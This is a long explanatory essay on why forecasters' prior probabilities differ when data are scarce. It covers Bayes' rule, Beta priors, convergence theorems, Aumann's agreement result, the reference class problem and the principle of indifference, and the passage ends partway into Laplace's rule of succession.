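# Why forecasters start from different probabilities when data are scarce

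## What is a prior probability, and why does it matter less as data accumulate?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that something will happen as a number between 0% and 100%. Weather services make such forecasts for rain, and insurers make them for house fires. Forecasters who work from the same good records usually arrive at similar numbers, so two actuaries with the same claims data seldom differ by much. For an event with no close precedent, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, careful people can differ by a factor of a hundred. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century formula for how a probability should change with new evidence, explains much of both the agreement and the disagreement.

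The calculation starts from the *prior probability*, or prior, which is the probability a forecaster gives an event before weighing the evidence specific to it. The *posterior probability* is the probability they give it afterward. For someone who hears a smoke alarm at breakfast, the prior that the kitchen is on fire might be one in ten thousand on any given morning. The alarm is evidence that raises this probability, though the posterior is still low if the household often burns toast. Whether a probability is a prior or a posterior depends partly on which evidence is being weighed, because yesterday's posterior serves as today's prior. A prior can therefore reflect a lifetime of experience from before the alarm.

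### Base rates, and views from outside and inside

An obvious source for a prior is a count of similar cases. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question is a *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often the event occurred within it. If 5% of a town's residents have red hair, then 5% is the base rate, and it is also the right probability for a resident chosen at random. Beck explains in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, that the step from count to probability is less secure elsewhere. In Beck's invented example, North Korea tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years. A forecaster might sensibly start from 5% for next year, but a missile test is a political decision, and its year is not chosen at random.

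The count also depends on which cases the forecaster includes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, annual inflation in the United States had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was about 20% or zero, depending on the window. Inflation then surged. Beck admits to having stuck too closely to base rates at the time, and concludes that forecasters should move away from them when underlying conditions have changed dramatically but otherwise be slow to do so.

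In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the *outside view* estimate from similar past cases, while those who take the *inside view* estimate from the details and causes of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen take the outside view when they ask how long the neighbors' kitchens took, and the inside view when they add up the builder's schedule. The terms "base rate", "outside view" and "prior" overlap, and forecasters often use them interchangeably, but a prior is only a number that somebody holds, and it may come from a careful count or a hunch.

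### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in *odds*, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, since 0.2 divided by 0.8 is 0.25, and 50% is odds of 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

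If it rains on 20% of days in a town, the prior odds of rain are 0.25. If three quarters of rainy days there and one quarter of dry days start with dark clouds, a dark morning has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. Counting days gives the same answer and shows why the rule works. Out of 1,000 days, 150 of the 200 rainy days and 200 of the 800 dry days start dark, so 150 of the 350 dark mornings lead to rain.

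People tend to neglect the first factor in this product. In an experiment that Beck recounts, Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants personality sketches, telling one group that they came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and another that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Suppose a sketch is twice as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. The probability that it describes an engineer should then be 46% in the first group and 82% in the second. Participants could state the mix correctly when asked about a random draw, but they largely ignored it once they had a sketch to read.

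Two people with different priors see the same dark sky. One starts with a 20% probability of rain (odds of 0.25) and the other with 50% (odds of 1). Both accept the likelihood ratio of 3, so their odds rise to 0.75 and 3, or probabilities of 43% and 75%. The first person's odds are a quarter of the second's both before and after. Whatever the evidence, two people who agree on its likelihood ratio multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds stays the same.

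Strong evidence can bring them close to agreement because near 0% and 100%, even very different odds correspond to similar probabilities. If the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the same two people would end at odds of 250 and 1,000, which are probabilities of 99.6% and 99.9%, and both would take an umbrella. Forecasters who start further apart need stronger evidence to agree. If they start at 0.1% and 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves them to 1% and 53%, which are further apart in percentage points than before. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 would move them to 91% and 99.9%.

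### Checking the numbers against outcomes

Bayes' rule keeps a forecaster consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the prior was any good. To check that, someone has to compare forecasts with what happened. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about thirty of them.

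Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 40 days in 100, someone who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The *Brier score* also reflects how well forecasts separate the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The forecaster who always says 40% averages 0.24. One who says 70% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels, averages 0.15. Both measures need many resolved forecasts, and priors matter less as those outcomes accumulate.

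### A worked example: two forecasters and a courier

Suppose two forecasters want to estimate the probability that a new courier will damage a parcel. Neither knows the courier's damage rate, so each spreads belief over all possible rates, from 0% to 100%. A *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to do this. It is a curve whose shape depends on the numbers a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Forecaster A uses Beta(1, 1), a flat line that treats every rate as equally plausible and has a mean of 50%. Forecaster B has dealt with couriers before and uses Beta(1, 19), which strongly favors low rates and has a mean of 5%.

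The convenience lies in what happens when data arrive. A Beta curve is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where p is the damage rate. The probability of a particular record with k damaged parcels out of n is p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies one by the other, the exponents add, and the result is another Beta curve, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The settings a and b thus act like imaginary past cases added to the real ones. A starts with the equivalent of two past parcels, one of them damaged, and B with the equivalent of twenty, one of them damaged. Both then add the real parcels to these counts.

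| Parcels observed | A, from Beta(1, 1) | B, from Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| 10, none damaged | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 10, one damaged | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| 100, ten damaged | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 1,000, one hundred damaged | 10.1% | 9.9% |

After ten undamaged parcels, B's estimate rests on thirty cases, of which twenty are imaginary. A's rests on twelve, of which two are imaginary. The data have pulled A down a long way and moved B only slightly, and A's figure is still two and a half times B's. After 1,000 parcels the imaginary cases make up 2% of B's total and 0.2% of A's, and an argument about which of them began in the right place would be an argument over a fifth of a percentage point. (A record that contains no events at all, however long, raises questions that come up later under neutral rules for a starting probability.)

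The strength of a prior matters here as much as its mean. A third forecaster with a Beta(50, 950) prior also starts at 5%, but holds that estimate as firmly as if they had already seen 1,000 parcels. The record of 100 damaged in 1,000 moves that forecaster only to 7.5%, because the prior carries as much weight as the record. How much data is enough therefore depends on how firmly people held their first opinion.

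As data accumulate, forecasters can converge faster on some questions than on others. *Merging of Opinions*, an online QuantEcon lecture for economists, simulates a skeptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, the skeptic gives heads a probability of 11% and the optimist 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by little more than one percentage point. They remain further apart on some long-run questions, such as whether the coin's true rate of heads is above or below a value near 64%. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the coin's future fell from 99 percentage points to 23.

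Agreement comes even more slowly when rates are low, which is discouraging for anyone who forecasts rare events. In the same lecture, 80 coins have rates that follow the skeptic's prior, so most of them seldom land heads. After 2,000 tosses, about a third of the coins still had a gap of 0.30 or more on that measure, and the slowest were coins that came up heads less than four times in a thousand. The optimist had given such low rates almost no weight at first, so needed a great many tails to take them seriously.

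### Same data, different priors: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The courier example uses a tidy family of curves, but David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the agreement it displays is much more general. Suppose two people watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule, but start with different priors about how the sequence will go. If every event with probability zero for the first person also has probability zero for the second, then the second must be certain that their forecasts will merge. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events in the rest of the sequence, will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in reverse, both people must be certain of this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-way condition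 in ordinary language as agreement on what events are possible, which still allows the two people to disagree about how probable those events are.

The proof tracks a ratio, which is the probability that one person had given to the whole record so far divided by the probability that the other had given to it. As long as the two predict different things, each new observation favors one of them and the ratio keeps moving. Blackwell and Dubins's condition forces the ratio to settle at a finite value above zero. Once it has settled, new observations no longer favor either person, which is possible only if both expect the same future. In QuantEcon's 600-toss run, the optimist had given the actual tosses nearly sixty times the probability that the skeptic had, and this ratio had almost stopped changing.

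The theorem is weaker than its summary suggests. It guarantees agreement only in the limit of endless data, with no bound on how long that takes. The guarantee also describes only what each person must expect given their own prior, so an outsider who thinks both are deluded can disregard it. QuantEcon adds that a smooth curve over all possible rates gives probability zero to any single exact rate, so the theorem does not cover a coin fixed at exactly 65%. The skeptic and the optimist do converge on that coin, but the guarantee comes from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It shows that both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed frequency, with a width that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

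### Same prior, different data: Aumann's theorem

Forecasters rarely have identical evidence. The best-known result on that situation assumes that people share a prior but have private information. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors face to face, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them.

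Aumann called the result mathematically trivial, and the argument is short. If the first person's posterior is common knowledge, that person would hold the same posterior, say 60%, in every situation that common knowledge doesn't rule out. The event's probability averaged over all those situations is therefore also 60%. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior. Since both people started from the same prior, the two averages are the same quantity, so their posteriors must be equal.

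Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias and the flat prior that forecaster A used for the courier. Two people each toss the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If one instead gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets three tails in four, their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many times the other tossed, a figure of 1/3 could come from one toss or from several, and each has reason to give more weight to their own tosses. They revise their probabilities and announce them again, which gives each of them more information. Aumann's theorem implies that they will continue until their probabilities match.

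Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a small counterexample from Aumann, adapted here to cards, shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and two people estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. The first person learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and the second learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose the card is the 1. The first person assigns a probability of 1/2 and the second assigns 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They still differ because the second person cannot rule out card 3, and with card 3 the first person would have been unsure of the second's answer. They can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities. When the second person announces 1/3, both know that the card is not the 4. If the first person then repeats 1/2, that rules out card 3, since with card 3 the first person would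 now have answered 0, and the second person moves up to 1/2.

Real conversations fall short of this in several ways. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but his statement of the theorem omits. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people what their shared prior is and that each of them updates on it in the prescribed way. Most of the debate since 1976, however, has been about whether people ought to share a prior at all.

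### Should everyone have the same prior?

Aumann took the assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who had argued in 1968 that differences in probability should come entirely from differences in information. On this view, two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's position, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He did not think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of the systematic biases that Tversky and Kahneman had described.

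Economists mostly adopted the assumption anyway. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why they let utilities (roughly, how much a person values each outcome) differ from person to person without a justification, but not probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, theorists derive both separately for each decision maker.

Hanson (2006) describes the state of the dispute a decade later. Aumann had by then argued that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality, since rational people with the same information should believe the same things. Morris and the economist Faruk Gul were not persuaded. Gul questioned the idea of a time before anyone had any information. A prior makes sense as people's state of mind before they learned something, but if there never was such a time, it is unclear what they are supposed to have shared.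 Hanson offers a condition that would settle the dispute. He argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors, so two people who keep different priors must also disagree about how they came to have them.

Forecaster B's Beta(1, 19) prior is exactly what forecaster A's flat prior would become after 18 undamaged parcels. B may have seen 18 parcels arrive intact, in which case telling A about them would remove the difference between their forecasts. But B may simply be more inclined to trust couriers, and then agreement is harder to reach because B has no such evidence to share. Aumann similarly said that methods for bringing a group's probabilities together make sense as an implicit exchange of information, but lose their purpose if the differences in priors are innate.

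People can seldom say which case they are in, because general experience is information that nobody can list. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), a paper on groups whose members can each act alone, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the assumption of identical priors problematic for practical disputes. They note that disagreements about whether a project is worth doing often persist after everybody has had a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate. Harsanyi's followers could reply that a briefing covers only what is easy to communicate. I see no observation that would show which side is right about people who have lived different lives.

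### When more data do not bring agreement

More data won't bring forecasters into agreement if one of them has given the truth a prior probability of zero, because prior odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. In QuantEcon's lecture, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Whether they watch 500 tosses or five million, each attributes every surprise to luck, and their forecasts for the next toss stay 45 percentage points apart. Few forecasters would assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has a similar effect over any amount of data a person could see in a lifetime.

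People who aren't dogmatic can also fail to converge if they disagree about what the evidence means, in other words about its likelihood ratio. The discussion so far has assumed that they agree. Suppose a factory goes ten months without a safety complaint. One inspector thinks a month without complaints is twice as likely in a safe factory as in an unsafe one. Another thinks it is twice as likely in an unsafe one, because staff there are afraid to speak. Both start at 50%. If each month counts as independent evidence, the first inspector ends up with odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the factory is safe, and the second with odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it is unsafe. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and each further month without a complaint moves them further apart.

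*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even small disagreements about what evidence means can persist as data accumulate. In the paper's setting, two people want to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and both watch an endless public sequence of signals, each "a" or "b". In the textbook version, both know how often "a" appears in each state, say 70% of the time in state A and 30% in state B. The long-run frequency then reveals the state, so they end in agreement whatever probabilities they started with.

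Acemoglu and colleagues consider two people who are each almost sure that the frequency of the signal "a" in state A will fall in a very narrow window, but who allow a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative. The first person expects 70%, give or take half a point, and the second 72%, so the windows are close but do not overlap. Suppose their priors for state A are 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. If the frequency is 70%, the first person becomes nearly certain of state A, while the second concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to 2/3. At 72%, the second becomes nearly certain and the first returns to 1/3. At 60%, both return to their priors. In the limit, as their doubt about the signals becomes negligible, their final probabilities differ by at least 1/3 whatever the frequency. Before the first signal, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the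 other will not.

A person's prior also affects how far they trust new data. Nuclear residue at one site is evidence of a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites might seem like proof, but residue in every building in the country would make most people suspect the instrument. Similarly, if two economists read a study that finds strong peer effects (the influence of classmates or coworkers on one another), the one who already believed such effects to be small is more likely to doubt the method, and so gives the study less weight.

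Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every textbook model, some vanishingly small doubt produces substantial lasting disagreement, though not every small doubt does. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability people assign to other frequencies falls with distance from the expected one. In the paper's main example, agreement survives if that probability falls as fast as in a normal bell curve, but can break down if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. The paper also proves that two people close to the textbook case will nearly agree for a long middle period before finer differences of interpretation pull them apart again. Since no forecaster has an endless record, that period may be what matters in practice, at least where data are plentiful.

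Even in this model, the two people come to agree on how often the signal will appear, but they still disagree about the state it is supposed to reveal. The courier's damage rate is itself a frequency, so a long enough record settles it. But an economist judging whether a policy will work in a particular country has only estimates from other places, and must still decide how much those places have in common with this one.

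## Why does general experience lead forecasters to different comparison cases?

The two forecasters who disagreed about the courier agreed on which cases to count, since every parcel was evidence about the same damage rate. For most questions about the future, forecasters must choose the comparison cases themselves. Someone estimating whether a government will fall this year must first decide which governments to compare it with, and over which years. Two people who decide this differently will start from different base rates, even if both read the historical record correctly.

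### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Beck traces it to John Venn, who observed in 1876 that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn imagined a thirty-year-old man named John Smith who lives in India and has cancer, and asked whether he would live another year. He supposed that 98 in 100 thirty-year-old men survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be correct because they describe different groups, and Smith belongs to all of them.

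Few people would hesitate over Smith, since cancer matters so much more than the other facts. In a harder example of Venn's, moving to Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Most doctors would advise an Englishman with tuberculosis using the figure for tuberculosis patients, but their belief that the disease matters more than birthplace comes from general medical knowledge rather than from either figure. Both figures could be correct whether nearly all English tuberculosis patients recovered in Madeira or nearly all died there.

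Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Venn had given similar advice, but he saw that the cases in a narrower class are more like the one in question and there are fewer of them. Suppose a baker wants to know the chance that a new bakery will close within a year. Of 50,000 new businesses nationwide, 20% closed. Luck hardly affects a figure based on so many cases, but most of those businesses weren't bakeries. Of the six bakeries that opened recently in the baker's town, three closed. That is 50%, but if the true rate were 20%, three or more of the six would still close about one time in ten, and if it were 80%, three or fewer would close equally often. The baker could get a steadier figure by adding bakeries from other towns, but those have different rents and customers, and the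 baker can't tell from the counts alone when to stop adding them.

The advice to go narrow also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Alfred was there. Going by the whole crowd, the probability that he sneaked in is 99%. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts in the crowd paid, which suggests 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which suggests 33%. Since he is the only Canadian scout, the narrowest class contains nobody else. (The head counts happen to give the answer away. If Alfred hadn't paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have, which makes eleven payers instead of ten. Someone who had only the percentages couldn't work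 this out.)

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. Theories of probability as degree of belief can avoid the problem only if they constrain belief so little that it becomes unclear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. Once a theory requires beliefs to respect the known frequencies, it has to specify which frequencies. A forecaster who calls 10% "just my prior" has the same problem. If the number reflects anything that has happened in the world, it reflects some set of cases, whether or not the forecaster could list them.

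### The dispute over Ghislaine Maxwell

In 2020, Metaculus asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive on 1 January 2021. Maxwell was in jail awaiting trial as an accomplice of Jeffrey Epstein, who had died in jail awaiting his own trial the year before. One forecaster started from actuarial tables, which put the risk of death for a 58-year-old American woman at 0.3%, and argued that raising the estimate to 10% would take implausibly strong evidence. Another thought the tables were a poor starting point because most of what mattered in Maxwell's case was unrelated to natural death. The second forecaster described the exchange in a comment on *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by the superforecaster David Manheim. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments.

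Moving from a probability of 0.3% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, and here the odds rise from 0.003/0.997, or about 0.0030, to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The first forecaster called the step a 33.3-fold increase in log-odds, but 33.3 is the ratio of the two probabilities. As another commenter suspected, multiplying log-odds has no useful meaning here, because evidence is added on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of the odds rises from −5.8 to −2.2, an increase of 3.6, which is the logarithm of 37. The correction slightly helps the first forecaster's case, since the evidence has to be a little stronger than the thread claimed.

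A likelihood ratio of 37 means that the facts about Maxwell would have to be 37 times as common among women of her age who were about to die as among those who were not. That would be a large ratio for natural causes, but the risks from different causes roughly add up. If the tables put her risk of natural death at 0.3%, a forecaster who gives her a 10% chance of dying must think that suicide, murder and anything else peculiar to her situation add about 9.7 percentage points. The tables contain almost no information about those added risks, because so few of the women in them were notorious defendants in jail.

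Rejecting the tables doesn't establish 10% either. A forecaster who turns to deaths in custody must again choose a comparison class. One is the many people awaiting trial in American jails, nearly all of whom survive. Another is the handful of famous defendants whose associates have died in jail. Either choice builds some facts into the prior. A forecaster who starts from prisoners has already used the fact that Maxwell was in jail, and would count it twice by raising the probability because of it.

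Maxwell lived to be convicted in 2021 and later appealed, according to the background to Good Judgment Open's *will the Supreme Court agree to hear an appeal from Ghislaine Maxwell* (2025), a question on another forecasting site. Her survival is very weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Someone who gave her a 0.3% chance of dying gave survival 99.7%, and someone who said 10% gave it 90%, so the outcome favors the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 30 similar defendants, all of them surviving, to favor it by 20 to 1, and the two forecasters would first have to agree on which defendants were similar.

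Such disagreements are much easier to settle when people make many predictions at once, as Roth and Tolbert show. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission within 12 weeks. The staff pick out the 1,000 patients to whom the first model gives clearly higher probabilities. Its predictions for them average 30%, while the second model's average 10%. If 280 of these patients are readmitted in that time, the second model's predictions were too low for this group, and the staff can correct them. They can repeat the process until the models no longer differ much on any large group of patients. But a single patient's outcome is compatible with both 30% and 10%, so a forecaster with only one patient, or one Maxwell, can't test the probabilities this way.

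### Experience as an unwritten class

Forecasters who lack a table rely on what they have seen, read and heard about. This general experience acts as an unwritten reference class. Suppose two people consider whether a new technology will transform an industry within ten years. One has spent a career hearing predictions of upheaval and recalls fifty of them, of which one came true. The other has watched trends outrun experts' expectations and recalls twenty steep trends that people dismissed, of which ten kept going. The first starts at 2% and the second at 50%, so their odds differ by a factor of 49 before either has looked at the technology. Like the Englishman with tuberculosis, the technology belongs to both classes.

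People's training affects which cases they think of. Manheim argues that a reference class always comes from some model of how the world works, so a demographer and a political scientist will choose different ones. Asked how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look up male life expectancy in North Korea, which is 68. Someone who thinks in terms of families would note that Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A political scientist would want to know how dictators fared, preferably dictators of small nuclear powers who had seen what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear program, but only one person fits that description. Manheim expects people who forecast the effects of AI to differ in the same way, with some comparing it to overpromoted technologies and others to the evolution of intelligence.

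People often don't notice that they have chosen a comparison class. Roth and Tolbert retell how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she took him for an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so people without uniforms would have been a far better class than the one she used out of habit.

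An unwritten class is hard to share because the forecaster can't list the cases in it. The person who recalls fifty failed predictions probably remembers the ridiculous ones best and has forgotten some dull ones that came true. They may also have decided what counted as "upheaval" only after seeing how things turned out. Two such people comparing notes can't easily tell whether they have a hundred different cases between them or the same fifty from the same books. Aumann's two people could learn from each other's probabilities because each knew how the other's number depended on the tosses, but someone who hears "2%, from experience" doesn't know what experience would have led the speaker to say 5%.

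Forecasters asked to explain a probability may honestly list their reasons and still leave out the cases behind it. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, wrote in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that experienced analysts have an imperfect understanding of which information they use, and believe they are weighing many factors when a few dominate their judgment.

### The evidence for the outside view

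Kahneman and Tversky found the same neglect of base rates that they saw with engineers and lawyers in an experiment on students' fields of study, which Beck also describes. One group estimated how common nine graduate specializations were. A second read a sketch of a student and ranked the fields by how well he resembled the students in them, and a third ranked them by how likely he was to be in each. The likelihood rankings followed the resemblance rankings much more closely than they followed the estimates of how common each field was.

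Kahneman had made this mistake himself, in a case he and Lovallo described in 1993. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and each member's estimate of how long the work would take fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert knew of a good reference class but didn't consider it until Kahneman asked him to.

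The best evidence on whether looking for comparison cases makes forecasts more accurate comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. Forecasters who had taken a short training course tagged 69% of the explanations of their forecasts with the principles they had applied. Only one principle, the use of comparison classes, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Part of this correlation may arise because careful people are more likely to look for comparison classes, or because easier questions have more obvious ones.

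Most of the tournament's questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Forecasters whose estimates differ a hundredfold are usually considering probabilities well below that range. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the tournament offered no direct evidence about long-range questions such as the future of advanced AI. He still concluded that people should take the outside view far more often than they naturally do, because skill on one sort of geopolitical question carried over to others. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case.

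### What counts as an outside view?

Two years later, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the term. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he reported that people in the effective altruism community, himself included, used it for many different things and should stop using it. Kahneman and Lovallo had meant reference class forecasting, but people also said "outside view" when they drew an analogy with a single past event, extended a trend, deferred to experts or distrusted a claim because it sounded weird. Kokotajlo had no objection to these methods as such, but he thought a shared name makes the same evidence seem to support them all. People can then trust a hunch about weird ideas because reference class forecasting did well in tournaments.

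In his own earlier review, from 2019, Kokotajlo cited a result from Tetlock as strong evidence for the outside view. In a smaller tournament that Tetlock ran between 1987 and 2003, simple rules that extended the recent trend in each case beat all the human experts. This result favors trend extrapolation, but it does not show how well the experts would have done by counting similar cases. The distinction matters when the two methods give different probabilities, as they would for the person who remembers failed predictions and the person who remembers trends, because both could claim to be taking the outside view.

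In reply, some readers defended the broader meaning because the methods have something in common and most intellectuals still neglect them. Another reader doubted that a ban would help, since people would just call their favorite analogy a "reference class", and proposed a test: if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. By this test, someone who predicts how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in previous years is using a reference class, while someone who picks five historical events with the same outcome and argues that a sixth belongs with them is probably drawing an analogy.

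The actuarial tables would probably fail the test for Maxwell, at least on causes of death. But the test requires a measure of difference, and people with different models of the world will disagree about which differences matter. Another reply argued that even the Christmas forecaster assumes this year resembles the last ten. On this view, reference class forecasting and analogy differ only in degree. The strongest remaining argument for Kokotajlo's proposal is that saying "reference class" invites people to ask which class it is and why it is the best one, while saying "outside view" makes both questions easy to avoid.

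### Using several classes at once

If no single class is right, a forecaster can consult several. Manheim recommends this, and Beck also suggests comparing the base rates from different classes and perhaps combining them. Using several classes protects against an unlucky choice and forces people to look beyond the first class that occurs to them. Forecasters can still disagree, however, about how much each class should count. Maxwell's risk of death comes to 1.3% with nine tenths of the weight on the actuarial tables and one tenth on a class that gives 10%, but 9% with the weights reversed.

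One commenter on Manheim's essay thought that an ensemble of reference classes should do better than a plain average, since some classes are less applicable than others, or so similar that they amount to the same class counted twice. Another wanted to weight each class by its relevance but saw no way to define the full set of classes. Even for a stock price, a forecaster could choose any subset of all stocks over any set of periods. In practice, forecasters weigh the classes that come to mind, and past experience determines which ones do, so this commenter advised allowing for extra uncertainty.

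Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but that finding a good model matters more. He gave the example of forecasting the price of Tesla shares six months ahead. The shares had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was useless as a guide when they stood at $1,800. The record of all stocks, or of car makers, was even worse. But if a forecaster treats the share price as a random walk, they need to estimate how much it moves, and option prices already reflect the market's estimate of that. Manheim recalled that in the original tournament some superforecasters built their own models from past prices, while he copied the probabilities implied by options and got much better Brier scores. He argued that the choice of reference class matters much less once a forecaster has such a model. He had no comparable model for the lifespans of dictators, and he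 called that question fundamentally hard.

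## Can a neutral rule supply the starting probability?

Forecasters who can't agree on a reference class might hope to set aside their experience and take a starting probability from a neutral rule. The oldest candidate is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favor one. It works well for dice because a die clearly has six faces that differ only in their markings. For most other questions, someone first has to decide what the possibilities are.

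### How to divide the possibilities

Suppose a host has no idea how a guest is traveling. If the host considers two possibilities, the train and anything else, indifference gives the train a probability of 1/2. If the host lists train, bus and car, the train gets 1/3. Splitting trains into local and express brings their total back to 1/2, although the host has learned nothing new about the guest. Insisting on the finest possible list doesn't help, because the host could always split some item further.

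The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a courier has to drive 60 miles and will average between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If every speed in that range is equally plausible, the probability of averaging more than 45 is 1/2. But the trip will take between one and two hours, and averaging more than 45 means arriving in under 80 minutes. If every duration is equally plausible, the probability is 1/3. A prior that is flat over speed is therefore uneven over duration, and vice versa.

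The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a straight line drawn at random across a circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Picking two random points on the edge and joining them gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking a random point inside the circle to be the line's midpoint gives 1/4. In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the answer is 1/2, because the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position and only 1/2 comes from a method that depends on neither. His argument shows that symmetry can sometimes determine a prior, but questions about wars and inventions rarely have a symmetry that everyone recognizes.

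The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo writes in *Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response* (2021) that statisticians gave up on truly uninformative priors around the turn of the century. A prior that is uninformative under one way of describing the unknown quantity, she writes, can be informative under another. Many statisticians still use default priors, but their aim is to let the data dominate. Mayo objects that this works against a common argument for priors, that they let people bring in background information. A default prior is also least useful for an event that has never happened, because the data then provide little information and the prior's arbitrary features still affect the answer.

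### Laplace's rule and Jeffreys's alternative

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, as forecaster A did with the courier's parcels. This gives his *rule of succession*, under which an event that has happened k times in n trials has a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of happening on the next trial.

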